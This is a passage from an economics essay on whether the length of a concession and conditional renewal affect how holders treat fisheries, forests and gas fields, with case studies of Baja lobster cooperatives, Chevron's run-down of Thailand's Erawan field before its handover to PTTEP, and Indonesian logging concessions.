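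This reverses part of the earlier result. Costello and Kaffine found that longer terms always make stewardship easier, because they bring the holder closer to being a permanent owner, and a permanent owner of the whole stock looks after it. When neighbours share the stock, even a permanent owner has reason to overfish. A very long term lets the holder overfish for decades before renewal comes up, and the threat of losing a renewal that far away hardly deters them.

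Shorter terms cost the grantor more in inspections, since it must inspect the stock before each renewal. Quérou and colleagues consider a grantor that always inspects in the last year of a term and may also inspect in other years. Its expected inspection costs fall as the term gets longer, so to minimize them it would choose the longest term on which every holder still complies.

Random checks give a holder more reason to comply if the grantor can expel it as soon as it fails one. Quérou and colleagues state that very long terms still fail under this arrangement, but in the coastal example that is true only when checks are rare. With 30% of the stock moving, a yearly chance of inspection above about 4% is enough to make the holder comply on a term of any length. At a 20% chance, a holder that cheats can expect to gain about 560 tonnes, compared with about 2,270 for one that complies. Spot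 checks could therefore replace short terms if the law allows expulsion mid-term.

Renewal also has to depend on the right measure. Quérou and colleagues considered renewing concessions whenever a holder's total catch over the term stays under a limit, but rejected this because a holder could respect the total and still overfish in some years. Tradable catch quotas can keep the total catch at the right level but still let holders buy quota to fish heavily in the areas that restock the others.

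This view also assumes that anyone who complies is certain to be renewed, and that assumption matters most when terms are short. By Costello and Kaffine's figures, a one-year lobster permit works only if the holder is at least 87% sure of getting the next one. So a grantor that shortens the term to restrain neighbours needs a better reputation for keeping promises than one that grants twenty years.

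On the Baja coast, the lobster stock spans all ten concession areas, so the problem arises there. The cooperatives deal with it partly outside the concession contracts. Their federation meets twice a year to discuss catches, trap limits and compliance, and has coordinated management of the stock.

### Measuring the stock, keeping the promise, wanting to stay

Both models depend on the grantor knowing how much of the asset remains. Costello and Kaffine assume it knows exactly, and they acknowledge leaving out monitoring and enforcement. Shellfish are a favourable case because they live on the sea floor, where divers can count them. McCay, Micheli and colleagues studied ten of the cooperatives in *Cooperatives, concessions, and co-management on the Pacific coast of Mexico*. They list the visibility and "legibility" of the resource among the reasons for the cooperatives' success, along with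 small scale and clear boundaries.

Even there, the holders help produce the evidence used to decide renewal. The government assigns a scientist to each yearly assessment, but the cooperatives pay for much of the data collection and employ their own biologists. Williamson's objection applies in full to a water main or a power network, whose condition is harder to observe than that of an abalone bed. What inspectors can establish in practice varies a good deal.

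Measurement errors and bad luck also weaken the incentive. Suppose a cooperative is 90% sure the government will renew its concession if it meets the target, but a warm year or a poor survey gives even a careful holder a one in ten chance of missing it. Its chance of renewal is then 81%, slightly too low to protect the abalone. Costello and Kaffine suggest that a cautious holder might respond by leaving a margin above the target. In the model, the opposite could also happen, since leaving a margin means giving up more of the harvest, which could tip a doubtful holder into mining the stock.

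The grantor must also be willing to renew good holders and drop bad ones. Mexico's record on renewing is encouraging. The Baja concessions are one example, and another is the Vigía Chico cooperative on the Caribbean coast, which received a 20-year lobster concession in 1968. Cunningham (2013), in a companion study from the same series, reports that the cooperative has won renewal twice by meeting the government's performance standards.

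Neither of Cunningham's studies describes a cooperative losing its area for failing to meet the conditions, so they cannot show how firm the threat is. An estimated 30,000 people benefit directly from the Baja lobster fishery, and refusing to renew those concessions would take away the living of whole villages. Suppose a lobster holder on a 20-year term expects an 80% chance of renewal, however much stock it leaves. It will not strip the stock, because it will probably be back, but it will leave only about 270 tonnes in the last year instead of 455. The condition therefore matters even when renewal is likely, but it works only if the holder believes it will be enforced.

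Quérou and colleagues show that when a grantor drops a holder, the harvest is the same whether a newcomer gets the concession by lottery or at auction, since an auction winner pays before it starts fishing and cannot get the money back by fishing harder. They also see an advantage of non-renewal over fines, because a poor community may be unable to pay a penalty, but the government can still decline to renew its concession.

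Finally, the holder has to want another term. The probability in Costello and Kaffine's formula covers only the grantor's decision, but a holder's doubt about whether it will want to continue has the same effect. If an abalone cooperative is 95% sure the government will renew and 80% sure its members will still want to fish, the chance that a new term will be worth anything is 76%, again below the 82% it needs. The right to sell a renewed concession would solve this, because a departing holder would then profit from qualifying for renewal. Quérou and colleagues find such sales harmless if the buyer takes on the same conditions and nobody buys up all the areas. According to Cunningham, Mexican law allows the title to pass to someone else only in rare cases.

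Even if a holder knows in advance which term will be its last, conditional renewal can protect the stock until then, because the final term is itself worth having. For the lobster holder, that term consists of nineteen ordinary catches and then the whole stock, together worth about 1,490 tonnes when valued one year before the term begins. A holder who is sure of getting it will leave 455 tonnes behind to qualify. In many other games where people cooperate because they expect to meet again, a known end date destroys cooperation from the start, as each player reasons backwards from the final round. Quérou and colleagues find, under stricter conditions, that neighbouring holders can also cooperate in every term but the last when the number of terms is known. At the end of the last term, the promise of renewal is worth nothing, and the grantor can protect the stock only by paying for what the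 holder leaves, charging for what is missing or setting the catch itself.

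## The view that the length of the term is the wrong thing to blame

People who propose longer rights or conditional renewal assume that holders will look after an asset if they have enough to gain from its future. Sceptics doubt that a longer term gives them enough to gain. An impatient holder may put almost no value on the extra years, and a state that cannot enforce its rules will not enforce them better over a longer term. In industries where holders compete for the next term, the approaching end date may even encourage them to invest.

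### When a growing stock is a bad investment

Suppose a stand of timber is worth 100 today and grows in value by 3% a year. In 30 years it will be worth about 243. To a company that can earn 10% a year elsewhere, 243 in 30 years is worth only about 14 today, so felling now pays about seven times as much as waiting. Waiting even one year loses money, because 103 next year is worth under 94 today. A permanent owner with the same alternatives would fell the stand at once, just as a company with a 20-year concession would, so the end date plays no part in the decision.

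In general, a stock that grows at a rate g is worth leaving for another year only if g exceeds the holder's discount rate i, since each unit left is worth (1 + g)/(1 + i) units today. The mathematician Colin Clark applied this to fisheries in 1973. He argued that a company with sole rights to a stock "might actually prefer extermination to conservation" (quoted in University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish*, 2007), whereas economists had mostly blamed overfishing on competition between boats. Fish multiply fastest, in percentage terms, when there are few of them and food is plentiful. If even that top rate is below the discount rate, the owner gains nothing by leaving any fish.

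In Costello and Kaffine's model, an end date matters only if a similar condition holds. A holder delays taking everything only if one ordinary year's profit, divided by the profit from taking everything, exceeds 1 − δ, which is roughly the interest rate. At 3% interest, the lobster holder's ordinary catch is 84 tonnes out of 539, or 16%, so it has good reason to wait. The abalone holder's is 11 out of 253, or a little over 4%, which is close to the threshold.

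### What a second harvest is worth

Tropical forests are well past that threshold, according to figures that Rice, Sugal and colleagues (2001), in *Sustainable Forest Management*, collected for the environmental group Conservation International. Most logged forests hold 50 to 100 cubic metres of commercial timber per hectare and add 0.5 to 2 cubic metres a year, or 0.5% to 4%. Real timber prices rose by 0.2% to 2.7% a year between 1961 and 2000, depending on the product. If volume and price each grow by about 2% a year, the timber's value grows by about 4%. Real interest rates in South America in the mid-1990s were 10% to 20% or more, compared with 4% in the United States.

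These rates greatly weaken the incentive that a longer term can provide. Repetto reported proposals for 70-year concessions, long enough for two harvests. Suppose the second harvest comes in year 35 and is worth as much as the first. For every 100 the company earns from the first harvest, the second adds 3.6 in today's money at a 10% discount rate, and 0.2 at 20%. The company would give up no more than that to protect the young trees. At 3%, the second harvest would add 36, and a longer term could change the company's behaviour a good deal. Costello and Kaffine cite a study by the economists Boscolo and Vincent that reached a similar conclusion about high discount rates.

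Many forest owners in Costa Rica have permanent, secure rights, which makes the country a useful comparison. Rice and colleagues report a study by Kishor and Constantino that compared the profits from four uses of forest land there. Stripping the forest of its saleable timber was the most profitable at every discount rate from 4% to 35%, and it earned about twice as much as managing the forest for later harvests. Because stripping was the most profitable even at 4%, impatience cannot be the whole explanation. In an old forest, new growth only replaces the trees that die, so an owner earns nothing by leaving the big trees standing and has a reason to sell them at any positive interest rate. The study did not follow what owners actually did, but Rice and colleagues also report finding almost no sustainable logging in Brazil's vast private forests.

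Rice and colleagues conclude that secure rights may be necessary but are probably not sufficient. Insecurity acts like an addition to the discount rate. A company that pays 10% interest and sees a 5% chance each year of losing its concession will leave trees standing only if they gain about 16% a year in value. Making the concession secure lowers that threshold to 10%. This would keep a fast-growing plantation gaining 12% a year standing, but a natural forest gaining 4% would be felled either way. Rice and colleagues fear that security could even speed up the felling, because a company sure of its rights takes less risk in buying the machinery for it.

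### Do rising costs protect the stock?

Fisheries economists have objected to Clark's conclusion. As a stock shrinks, each remaining fish takes more fuel and time to find, so an owner who cares only about profit will stop fishing before catching the last one. Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn tested this on two Pacific tuna stocks and on Australian tiger prawns and orange roughy. They calculated that profits would turn negative long before the stock ran out. Once the fish reached the target abundance, boats needed 20% to 30% less effort for the same or a slightly smaller catch.

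Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, maintained that fears of extinction under private ownership were "not baseless". In a comment under the same title, Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton replied that one cannot presume extermination even when the discount rate is much higher than the stock's very low growth rate.

An earlier study, Cropper's *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (1988), helps to explain how both sides can have a point. Its model has an owner whose profit is not proportional to the harvest. When the discount rate exceeds the growth rate, the owner exhausts a small stock but may conserve a large one. If a species needs a minimum population to survive, eliminating a stock just above that minimum can be profitable even at a low discount rate, because recovery would take so long. The outcome can therefore depend on how far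 earlier holders depleted the stock.

But the dispute is mostly about extinction, and a holder can run a stock down far without destroying it. Rising costs also protect some resources less than others. The nearly 200 sawmills in Paragominas, a town in the Brazilian Amazon, had used up the timber in an ever wider circle around it, and the average distance to the logs rose by 38% between 1990 and 1995. Rice and colleagues report that many of the larger mills responded to higher costs by processing more wood, to spread their fixed costs. Average output rose from 4,300 to 5,600 cubic metres a year while profit margins fell from 15% to 2%. These mills competed with one another for timber, so they do not show what a single owner would have done.

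### How much impatience renewal can offset

Costello and Kaffine's formula is the best reply to the argument from impatience. A holder who discounts the future fairly heavily may still look after the stock if renewal is likely enough. The table applies their formula to lobster at 5%, the highest interest rate they used, and at three higher rates.

| Interest rate | Lowest chance of renewal that works, 10-year term | 20-year term | Practically permanent term |
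|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 36% | 26% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% | 45% |
| 20% | 77% | 75% | 74% |
| 30% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

At 5%, a longer term is a real substitute for a firmer promise of renewal. At 20%, doubling the term from 10 to 20 years lowers the required chance of renewal by only two percentage points, and making the term practically permanent lowers it by one more. A government dealing with a holder at 20% would do better to make its promise more credible than to lengthen the concession.

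When the interest rate equals the growth rate, the required chance of renewal is 100% for a term of any length. Above that point, no chance of renewal is high enough. The limit is an interest rate of 34% for lobster. For a forest that gains 4% a year, it is about 4%, far below the rates South American loggers paid to borrow.

Another problem is that the formula's target is the stock a permanent owner with the holder's interest rate would leave. In the lobster example, the target falls from 426 tonnes at an interest rate of 5% to 206 tonnes at 20%. A patient government that wants the larger stock therefore has to offer an impatient holder more than the table implies.

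A government could pay the holder directly, but this may be expensive. Rice and colleagues cite an estimate that leaving the marketable trees uncut in one stand in the Brazilian state of Pará cost the owner about $2,885 a hectare at a 10% interest rate. Costa Rica in the 1990s paid farmers about $50 a hectare each year for managing their forest. At the same interest rate, that payment would be worth only about $500 a hectare today even if it continued forever.

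### Rules that nobody checks

Governments also try to make impatient companies follow cutting rules, such as a ban on felling young trees. *Sustainable Forest Management* (Ruzicka and Moura Costa, 1997), a report for Britain's aid agency, describes forest services in the tropics as generally underfunded, understaffed and often corrupt. It cites figures of between 1,000 and more than 100,000 hectares of forest for each member of staff. Fines are usually low, so companies often find it cheaper to break the rules. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Rethinking Forest Resource Use Contracts in Latin America* also lists governments' lack of capacity and political will to impose management among the main obstacles to better forestry.

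If a company can gain 10,000 by felling undersized trees and has a 5% chance of getting caught, only a fine above 200,000 will deter it. That threshold does not depend on the length of the concession, and the same officers who cannot police a 20-year concession would have to police a 70-year one. Some forest services therefore prefer short renewable contracts, which let them drop a bad company without a dispute, and Ruzicka and Moura Costa note the argument that long contracts weaken the state's control.

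In the general model in Copeland and Taylor's *Trade, tragedy and the commons*, everyone uses a shared resource as if there were no rules when the users are many and short-lived, the resource grows slowly, and the government has little power to punish them.

Longer terms can help with enforcement when the penalty is losing the concession. Suppose the concession earns 50,000 a year and the company discounts at 10%. With two years left, the concession is worth about 87,000, so a 5% chance of losing it costs the company about 4,300, and felling the undersized trees still pays. With twenty years left, the same chance costs about 21,000 and the company obeys. The threat works only if the government really does cancel concessions, and it weakens as the later end date approaches. Conditional renewal requires less work from officials, who could concentrate on one thorough inspection before each renewal.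 But an official who takes bribes to overlook illegal felling can also take one to approve the renewal.

People who doubt some of the standard remedies may still support longer terms. Paris and Ruzicka (1991), in *Barking up the wrong tree*, a book for the Asian Development Bank, opposed higher timber charges. They argued that a levy on each cubic metre would leave a careful operator with less money to maintain the forest. Rice and colleagues quote this passage and also list Paris and Ruzicka among the supporters of secure tenure.

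### Competing for the next term

Companies that run trains or cable networks have no stock to strip, and the sceptical argument there concerns rivalry between bidders. If a city repeats Demsetz's auction at the end of each term, the present holder can bid again, and its recent conduct may affect its chances. The holder will then make a late investment if

s + Δp × V > c

where c is the cost, s is what the investment saves before handback, Δp is how much it raises the chance of winning, and V is what the next term is worth today. The pump repair with two years left cost 100 and saved 56. Suppose the next term lasts five years and brings in 100 a year more than the company could earn elsewhere. At 5% interest that prize is worth about 393 today, so the company makes the repair if it adds 11 percentage points to its chance of winning.

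A longer next term is a bigger prize, so if it runs for twenty years, the repair has to add only 4 points. But twenty-year terms also bring a quarter as many contests, and a holder in year 3 of 20 has little reason to impress anyone. Longer terms therefore strengthen the incentive in the final years but make it rarer overall.

In Demsetz's ideal auction, so many firms bid that the winner earns only a normal return. The prize, V, would then be about zero, and no company would spend money to win it. The argument therefore works only if competition is imperfect or the grantor judges bidders on more than price.

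A holder can also invest to gain an advantage over rival bidders. Affuso and Newbery suggest that British train operators on shorter contracts invested more because spending near the end showed the regulator that they were committed, raised rivals' costs of entry and discouraged them from bidding. The operators could afford this because leasing companies owned most of the trains and bore most of the risk that nobody would want the trains later.

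Timing matters because a station repainted in the first year looks shabby by the seventh. For the same reason, a holder has more to gain from work the grantor will notice than from work that keeps the asset sound. Repainting a station might benefit the holder even if it saves no money, but greasing a hidden bearing would have to save money to be worthwhile. Conditional renewal avoids some of this waste if the stated condition covers hidden parts such as the bearing. If the new equipment mainly makes it harder for rivals to compete, the public may pay for it through weaker bids in the next auction.

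Affuso and Newbery also consider a cause of late investment unrelated to re-award. Suppose new trains cost 100 and will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal odds, depending on next year's passenger numbers. Ordering now gains 20 on average. Waiting a year and ordering only if passengers come gains 80 half the time, or about 38 on average in today's money, as long as the delay costs little. A company with a permanent monopoly would wait too, so late spending alone does not show that a holder is competing for the next term.

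The main weakness of this argument is that a holder who expects to lose has little reason to invest. If new trains would raise a company's chance of winning from 2% to 3%, Δp is 0.01, and the trains add less than 4 to the expected value of the prize of 393. A company certain to win has equally little to gain, so the incentive is strongest when the contest is close and the investment could decide it. Laffont and Tirole favoured protecting weak holders partly because such holders would otherwise stop investing. Competition for the next term may therefore do least for the assets most at risk, those held by an operator that has given up on staying.

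Impatience also weakens the incentive. At a 20% discount rate, the twenty-year prize is worth about 338 instead of 1,130, so the repair has to raise the chance of winning by 16 percentage points instead of 4 to be worthwhile. A logging company that borrows at such rates is unlikely to preserve a forest to improve its chances in the next auction.

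## How much output is lost when an oil or gas concession expires

An operator can hope to win the next term only until the grantor picks someone else. The American oil company Chevron lost the contest for Erawan, one of Thailand's two main gas fields, in December 2018, with more than three years left on its concession. By the time it handed the field over in April 2022, output had fallen by about 70%.

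### Chevron loses the auction

Unocal, an American company that Chevron bought in 2005, discovered the field in 1973 and began producing gas in 1981. The concession ran from 1972 to 2012, and the government then extended it by ten years, according to Hart Energy's *Chevron says no arbitration now over Thai energy dispute*.

In 2016 Prasert Sinsukprasert, the head of the Thai government's energy planning office, warned that the companies running Erawan and its neighbour Bongkot were unlikely to invest more before their concessions expired in 2022 and 2023. According to the Bangkok Post's *Thailand risks facing serious LNG shortage*, he thought the worst case would be a change of operator, because a newcomer would need time to build facilities before producing.

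The ministry meant to name the winners by mid-2017 but did so only in December 2018. Chevron and its Japanese partner Mitsui Oil Exploration bid for both fields against PTTEP, the exploration arm of Thailand's state-owned oil and gas company PTT. PTTEP won both, with Mubadala Petroleum of the United Arab Emirates as its partner at Erawan. PTTEP had offered to sell gas more cheaply than its rival, at 116 baht (about $3.50) per million British thermal units of heat, according to the Bangkok Post's *PTTEP wins both petroleum concessions in Gulf of Thailand*. An auction decided on price, as Demsetz had proposed, gives the current holder little credit for having maintained the field well.

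At the time Erawan was producing 1,240 million cubic feet a day, the unit used for output below. The Bangkok Post's *PTTEP stepping up search for additional gas supply* reported that the new contract required at least 800, so the government had already accepted a fall of about a third.

### A field that needs new wells every year

Erawan's gas lies in many small pockets that empty quickly, so output drops unless the operator keeps drilling into new ones. Energy Voice, an energy news site, reported that Chevron raised output to a record of just over 1,400 in 2014 by drilling 300 to 400 wells a year.

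Chevron used to publish a running total of its wells in Thailand. The company fact sheet Chevron's *upstream business in Thailand* (2018) gives a total of 7,500 at the end of July 2018. Comparing this with the totals in the 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024 editions shows how fast Chevron drilled between editions.

| Period | Wells drilled in all Chevron's Thai fields | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
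| August 2018 to August 2019 | 330 | 305 |
| September 2019 to June 2020 | 135 | 162 |
| July 2020 to July 2021 | 75 | 69 |
| August 2021 to July 2022 | 40 | 40 |
| August 2022 to May 2024, without Erawan | 203 | 111 |

These totals include fields that Chevron kept after 2022, so they do not show exactly how much it cut at Erawan. But the last row suggests that Chevron was unlikely to have lost interest in Thailand as a whole. After the handover it drilled about one well a year for each of its wellhead platforms (the small offshore structures that wells are drilled from), the same rate as before the cuts. It had only about 100 platforms by then, compared with 283 in 2018.

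Low prices explain some of the slowdown. PTTEP's average selling price fell from $47 per barrel of oil equivalent in 2019 to $39 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, according to its *56-1 One Report* (2021). The price rose to $43 in 2021, yet Chevron drilled even less that year.

Total spending fell by only about a quarter, while the number of new wells fell by more than three quarters. The fact sheets imply that Chevron and its partners spent about $1.7 billion in Thailand in 2018 and $1.3 billion in 2021. These spending figures are rough, because the sheets also give the running total in baht, and it falls between two editions, which a running total cannot do. The smaller drop in spending suggests that the companies were still paying to run their existing operations, which fits the pattern in which new investment stops well before routine upkeep.

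### When a well stops being worth drilling

Erawan's output fell from 1,042 to 545 between May and December 2021, or nearly 9% a month, and kept falling at about that rate until the handover. Suppose a single well declines by 9% a month, costs 100 to drill and yields gas worth 120 over its life. Ignoring interest and running costs, the departing holder and its successor would share the gas as follows.

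| Months left when the well starts | Gas the holder sells | Gas left for the next holder | Least payment that gets the well drilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 108 | 12 | none needed |
| 18 | 98 | 22 | 2 |
| 12 | 81 | 39 | 19 |
| 6 | 52 | 68 | 48 |

The cutoff works as it did for the pump repair, and here it comes about 19 months before the concession ends. Based on this cutoff alone, Chevron would have kept drilling wells like this until about September 2020. A richer well, worth 200 over its life, would have been profitable to drill until about seven months before the handover. The cutoff can't fully explain the cut in drilling, because Chevron had already halved its drilling by June 2020.

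The need for new platforms may explain some of the difference. Once the wells on a platform have drained the pockets within reach, the operator needs a new platform, which pays for itself only over several rounds of drilling. PTTEP later installed 12 platforms to drill its first 300 or so wells. A holder with two or three years left might reasonably drill from its existing platforms and build few new ones, so its drilling would decline as good locations ran out. The other likely reason is a dispute over who would eventually remove the equipment.

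### The removal bill and the locked gate

Offshore platforms must be removed when a field is exhausted, which should happen at Erawan in the early 2030s. A 2016 Thai rule requires companies to pay for removing everything they have installed, including equipment that a successor will keep using. Chevron argued that its 1971 contracts made it responsible only for equipment that was no longer usable at handover. In June 2019 the energy ministry asked Chevron to pay the full removal cost in advance, which a Thai newspaper put at about $2.5 billion.

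Chevron began arbitration, suspended it in 2019 for talks, and resumed it in October 2020. By then the estimated decommissioning cost was around $2 billion (Tanakasempipat, 2020, *Chevron resumes arbitration in Thai gas dispute*). If Thailand was right, each new platform would have added to Chevron's decommissioning bill, even though Chevron would never sell most of the platform's gas. This would discourage new platforms long before the end date alone would.

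PTTEP wanted to install platforms and start drilling before the handover, a plan that required access to the field about two years ahead. Chevron agreed in 2019 to let it carry out surveys, but Energy Voice reported in June 2021 that the concession did not oblige Chevron to allow more. That month a source at PTTEP told the Bangkok Post that it was "too late now". The companies signed a full access agreement on 21 December 2021, four months before the handover. Energy Voice reported that industry observers saw the removal dispute as one reason for Chevron's reluctance to grant access.

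Both sides could have profited from a deal in this case, but they did not reach one. PTTEP was willing to pay for its own wells, so nobody had to work out a fair price for Chevron's. But access was one of the few things Chevron had that Thailand urgently wanted, and giving it away would have weakened Chevron's position in a $2 billion dispute.

The early auction made this worse. The government chose PTTEP 40 months before the concession ended, which gave PTTEP time to prepare but also made Chevron a departing holder for all that time. An early decision is useful only if the newcomer can start work before the handover. Otherwise the grantor would do better to keep the present holder in the running for longer.

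### Handover and recovery

PTTEP took over the Erawan gas field on 24 April 2022, when it was producing 376 million standard cubic feet a day, according to AOG Digital's *PTTEP Becomes Official Operator of Erawan, Bongkot Offshore Fields* (2022). PTTEP expected output to fall to between 250 and 300 million before its new wells came in. Output fell as low as 210 million before recovering to 400 million in mid-2023, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *PTTEP increases natural gas production from G1/G6 Gulf of Thailand project* (2023). It reached 800 million on 20 March 2024, almost two years after the handover (PTTEP, 2024).

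| Date | Output, million cubic feet a day |
|---|---|
| December 2018, when Chevron lost the auction | 1,240 |
| January 2020 | 1,250 |
| October 2020 to June 2021, average | about 1,050 |
| July to December 2021, average | just over 700 |
| December 2021 | 545 |
| 24 April 2022, handover | 376 |
| End of June 2023 | 400 |
| 20 March 2024 | 800 |

(Energy Voice dates the average of just over 700 to the second half of 2022, but the article appeared before the handover, so it must mean 2021.)

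If output averaged about 300 million cubic feet a day from the handover to June 2023 and 600 million from then until March 2024, the shortfall against the contract came to about 270 billion cubic feet, or eleven months of output at the promised rate. Most of that gas is probably still in the ground. The reservoir cannot have been badly damaged, since output returned to 800 million cubic feet a day, although Energy Voice had warned that a pause in drilling could lower the pressure enough to ruin it. Thailand went without the gas when it needed it, and had to buy a replacement.

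Thailand replaced the lost gas with liquefied natural gas (LNG), just after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had sent LNG prices soaring. Reuters' *Thailand faces perfect storm as it seeks more LNG supply* reported in March 2022 that the regulator had raised the year's planned imports to 9.7 million tonnes, from 6.4 million in 2021, to offset Erawan's decline. Actual imports were 8.1 million tonnes in 2022 and 11.3 million in 2023, according to Argus Media's *Thailand's gas production key to future LNG imports* (2024). In August 2022 the regulator raised household electricity prices to a record 4.72 baht per unit. It attributed the increase mainly to LNG bought to replace lost Gulf production, according to Nation Thailand's *Electricity price will rise to THB4.72/unit from Sept as tariff hiked* (2022).

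Gulf gas cost at most $5 to $6 per million British thermal units, which is about the heat in a thousand cubic feet. LNG bought at short notice cost three to four times as much, according to the Bangkok Post's *Erawan output set to normalise next year*. Replacing all 270 billion cubic feet with this LNG would have cost roughly $3 billion to $4.5 billion extra. The true figure is probably lower, because PTTEP planned to get 200 to 250 million cubic feet a day more from its other fields.

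Even so, the gap may have cost Thailand more than the roughly $2 billion it was disputing with Chevron, though nobody could have known this in 2020. At the $10 to $12 that LNG cost under long-term contracts, the same gas would have cost only about $1.5 billion extra, so holding out for the removal money may have looked like a reasonable gamble.

### Bongkot, where the operator stayed

Bongkot faced the same government, auction and removal rule as Erawan, and PTTEP became the operator under both new contracts on the same day, though Bongkot's old concessions ran out in stages, in 2022 and 2023. The difference from Erawan is that PTTEP already operated Bongkot under the old concessions.

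PTTEP operated Bongkot before the handover, not the French company TotalEnergies, as Energy Voice reports. In 2017 PTTEP described itself as the operator, with 44.4% of the field, alongside Total with 33.3% and Shell with 22.2%. The law firm Slaughter and May, which advised PTTEP when it bought Shell's share, also names it as the operator. PTTEP took over as operator in 1998, according to *Wooing the state oil companies*, a company history from Equinor, the Norwegian company that was once a partner in the field.

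Bongkot produced 928 in early 2017 and 870 in December 2018, and PTTEP planned to produce 700 from April 2022. Output was due to fall by about a fifth after the auction, compared with 70% at Erawan. Energy Voice gives much lower figures, 500 to 550 since the end of 2017, which do not match the government data from the time of the auction. If they are right, most of Bongkot's decline came before the auction, when PTTEP could not be sure of staying either. Output did not collapse on either set of figures once PTTEP knew it would stay.

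The two fields are not fully comparable. PTTEP drilled at most 60 to 80 wells a year at Bongkot, according to a source who spoke to Energy Voice, so a pause would presumably have done less harm there. Bongkot's output also dipped. Judging by Argus Media's monthly figures, it was producing less than about 640 in March 2023 and about 800 by October. Total still owned a third of the old concession but had no share in the new one, so it had little reason to pay for late wells. This may have contributed to the dip, though there is no direct evidence.

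### Was Chevron running the field down?

In its handover statement, PTTEP blamed the low output on "the absence of continuous development and drilling activity", but did not allege a breach of contract. Chevron described itself as "a prudent operator" that had met all its obligations. Both accounts can be right, because a company that will lose its wells in a year acts prudently for its shareholders when it stops drilling.

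Whether this counts as run-down depends on what a permanent owner would have done. PTTEP, which had a ten-year contract, drilled more than 300 wells in its first two years and then planned over 300 more. This suggests Erawan still had plenty of gas worth drilling for. PTTEP is state-backed and had promised to reach 800 million cubic feet a day, so some of its wells may have lost money. But Gulf gas cost about half as much as LNG even at long-term prices, so most of the wells were probably worthwhile for Thailand as a whole. By that standard Chevron did run the field down in response to the end date, which does not imply bad faith.

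Chevron's defenders blame the government. Industry sources told Energy Voice that Chevron had been discussing the coming decline with officials since 2013. They said Chevron warned in 2016 that just keeping output level would take heavy investment, which it could not make without knowing who would operate the field.

The warning proved correct, but uncertainty did not visibly hold Chevron back at first. Output averaged about 1,300 from 2015 to 2019, and the drilling rate fell only after the auction had settled whether Chevron would stay. The wells empty so quickly that they would still have paid for themselves in those years, and Chevron also had some chance of staying to sell the rest of the gas. The effects of these two reasons can't be separated using the figures.

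A longer term would not have removed the problem, because Chevron and its predecessor had already held Erawan for half a century. In 2019 Chevron was in the same position as Repetto's logging company near the end of a 70-year concession. It might have helped if the original contract had given the next operator access for the last two or three years and settled the rule on removal costs.

### Rokan and drilling before the handover

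In the same year, 2018, Indonesia told Chevron that it would lose a second large field, the Rokan oil block on Sumatra, to the state company Pertamina in August 2021. Energy Voice reported that Chevron then began to scale down its investment and that production suffered. Chevron responded the same way in Thailand, although the government, the resource and the contract were different. That makes it less likely that Erawan's decline resulted purely from a bad quarrel.

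Indonesia's oil and gas regulator, SKK Migas, instead signed an agreement with Chevron in September 2020 to speed up drilling. This was eleven months before the handover and about two years after Indonesia told Chevron that it would lose the block. For the 120-unit well in the table, a payment of between 19 and 39 with a year left would make both sides better off. With six months left, the holder would need at least 48, so a regulator saves money by signing early. The agreement shows that a departing operator will drill on the right terms, but it doesn't show how much oil was saved.

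The old operator has little reason to drill cheaply or choose the best spots when someone else covers its costs. Letting the new operator in early avoids this problem, because it pays for its own wells and will choose them with care. But it has to share platforms with a company that may not want it there, and the two must agree on who is responsible for an accident. PTTEP never got far enough to face these difficulties.

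### No rush to empty the field

There is little sign that Chevron extracted gas from Erawan faster as its concession neared expiry. Its gas deliveries from all its Thai fields fell from 1,859 in July 2018 to 1,800 in August 2019, 1,371 in June 2020 and 1,163 in July 2021. By contrast, the holder of a lobster concession in Costello and Kaffine's model would take everything in the last year.

The only odd period is the first half of 2021, when output at Erawan stayed near 1,050 even though Chevron was drilling few wells. Output then began to fall by 9% a month. Chevron may have been running its existing wells harder. Or it may have been selling gas from wells it had held back in 2020, since demand was recovering from the pandemic and the buyer decides how much gas to request. PTTEP's sales rose in those months partly because customers requested more gas from its Gulf fields (Offshore, 2021).

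The geology better explains why there was no rush to extract. A fisherman can empty a bed with the boats he already has, but gas from a new pocket requires a new well, and a concession holder about to leave has little reason to pay for one. Extracting faster at Erawan would have required more investment, so the short horizon that reduced drilling also left most of the gas in the ground.

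## Whether longer logging concessions protect forests

Extracting the remaining gas at Erawan would have taken hundreds of new wells, but a logging company can strip a forest with the trucks and chainsaws it already owns. If fixed terms ever lead holders to take too much, tropical forests are a likely place to find it. Governments have also granted logging rights for terms from one year to several decades, so researchers can compare short terms with long ones.

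### One harvest per concession

Most tropical concessions use selective logging, in which the company fells only the large trees of species it can sell and leaves the smaller trees to grow for the next harvest. The time between harvests on the same ground is called the cutting cycle. In the Brazilian Amazon, companies may generally fell trees at least 50 centimetres thick, on a cutting cycle of 25 to 35 years (Sist, Piponiot and colleagues, 2021, *Sustainability of Brazilian forest concessions*).

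Suppose a forest has a 35-year cutting cycle. The company divides it into 35 blocks and logs one a year, so the first block is ready again when the company has finished the last. With a 20-year concession, the company logs 20 blocks once each. The first block is due for its second harvest in year 36, long after the company has gone, which is why Repetto saw little reason for such a company to protect the young trees.

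The company also has an incentive to fell the other 15 blocks before year 20, because they still hold all their old trees and anything left standing then goes to somebody else. If it cut all 15 in the last five years, along with its normal block each year, it would be felling at four times the planned rate.

A 35-year concession removes one reason to rush, because the company has time to log every block before it leaves. But it is too short for a second harvest, which would require the 70-year terms that foresters proposed.

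### Indonesia's 20-year concessions

Indonesia opened the forests of its outer islands to large-scale logging in 1967. Companies received concessions called HPHs (*Hak Pengusahaan Hutan*, or forest exploitation rights), which eventually covered about 62 million hectares. Besides the 20-year contract and 35-year cutting cycle that Repetto described, the rules set a minimum trunk diameter of 50 centimetres for felling.

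By the time President Suharto resigned in 1998, only 389 of 652 concessions were still operating, according to Barr in *Timber Concession Reform*. Companies had given up or lost 77 others before their 20-year terms ended. The forestry ministry declined to renew another 186 when their first contracts expired.

The ministry made a real threat by refusing 186 renewals, but it did not publish its reasons. A company that did not know the conditions for renewal had no reason to leave more trees standing. The refusals may only have lowered every holder's expected chance of renewal.

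Few of the 263 closed concessions went to new long-term holders. Other companies received 33, and 147 went to state forest enterprises for "rehabilitation". Industry observers told Barr that the state enterprises often let private companies, sometimes including the former holder, log the same ground again before its 35 years were up. One official said the enterprises sometimes lacked the money for replanting and let companies log part of an area to pay for replanting the rest.

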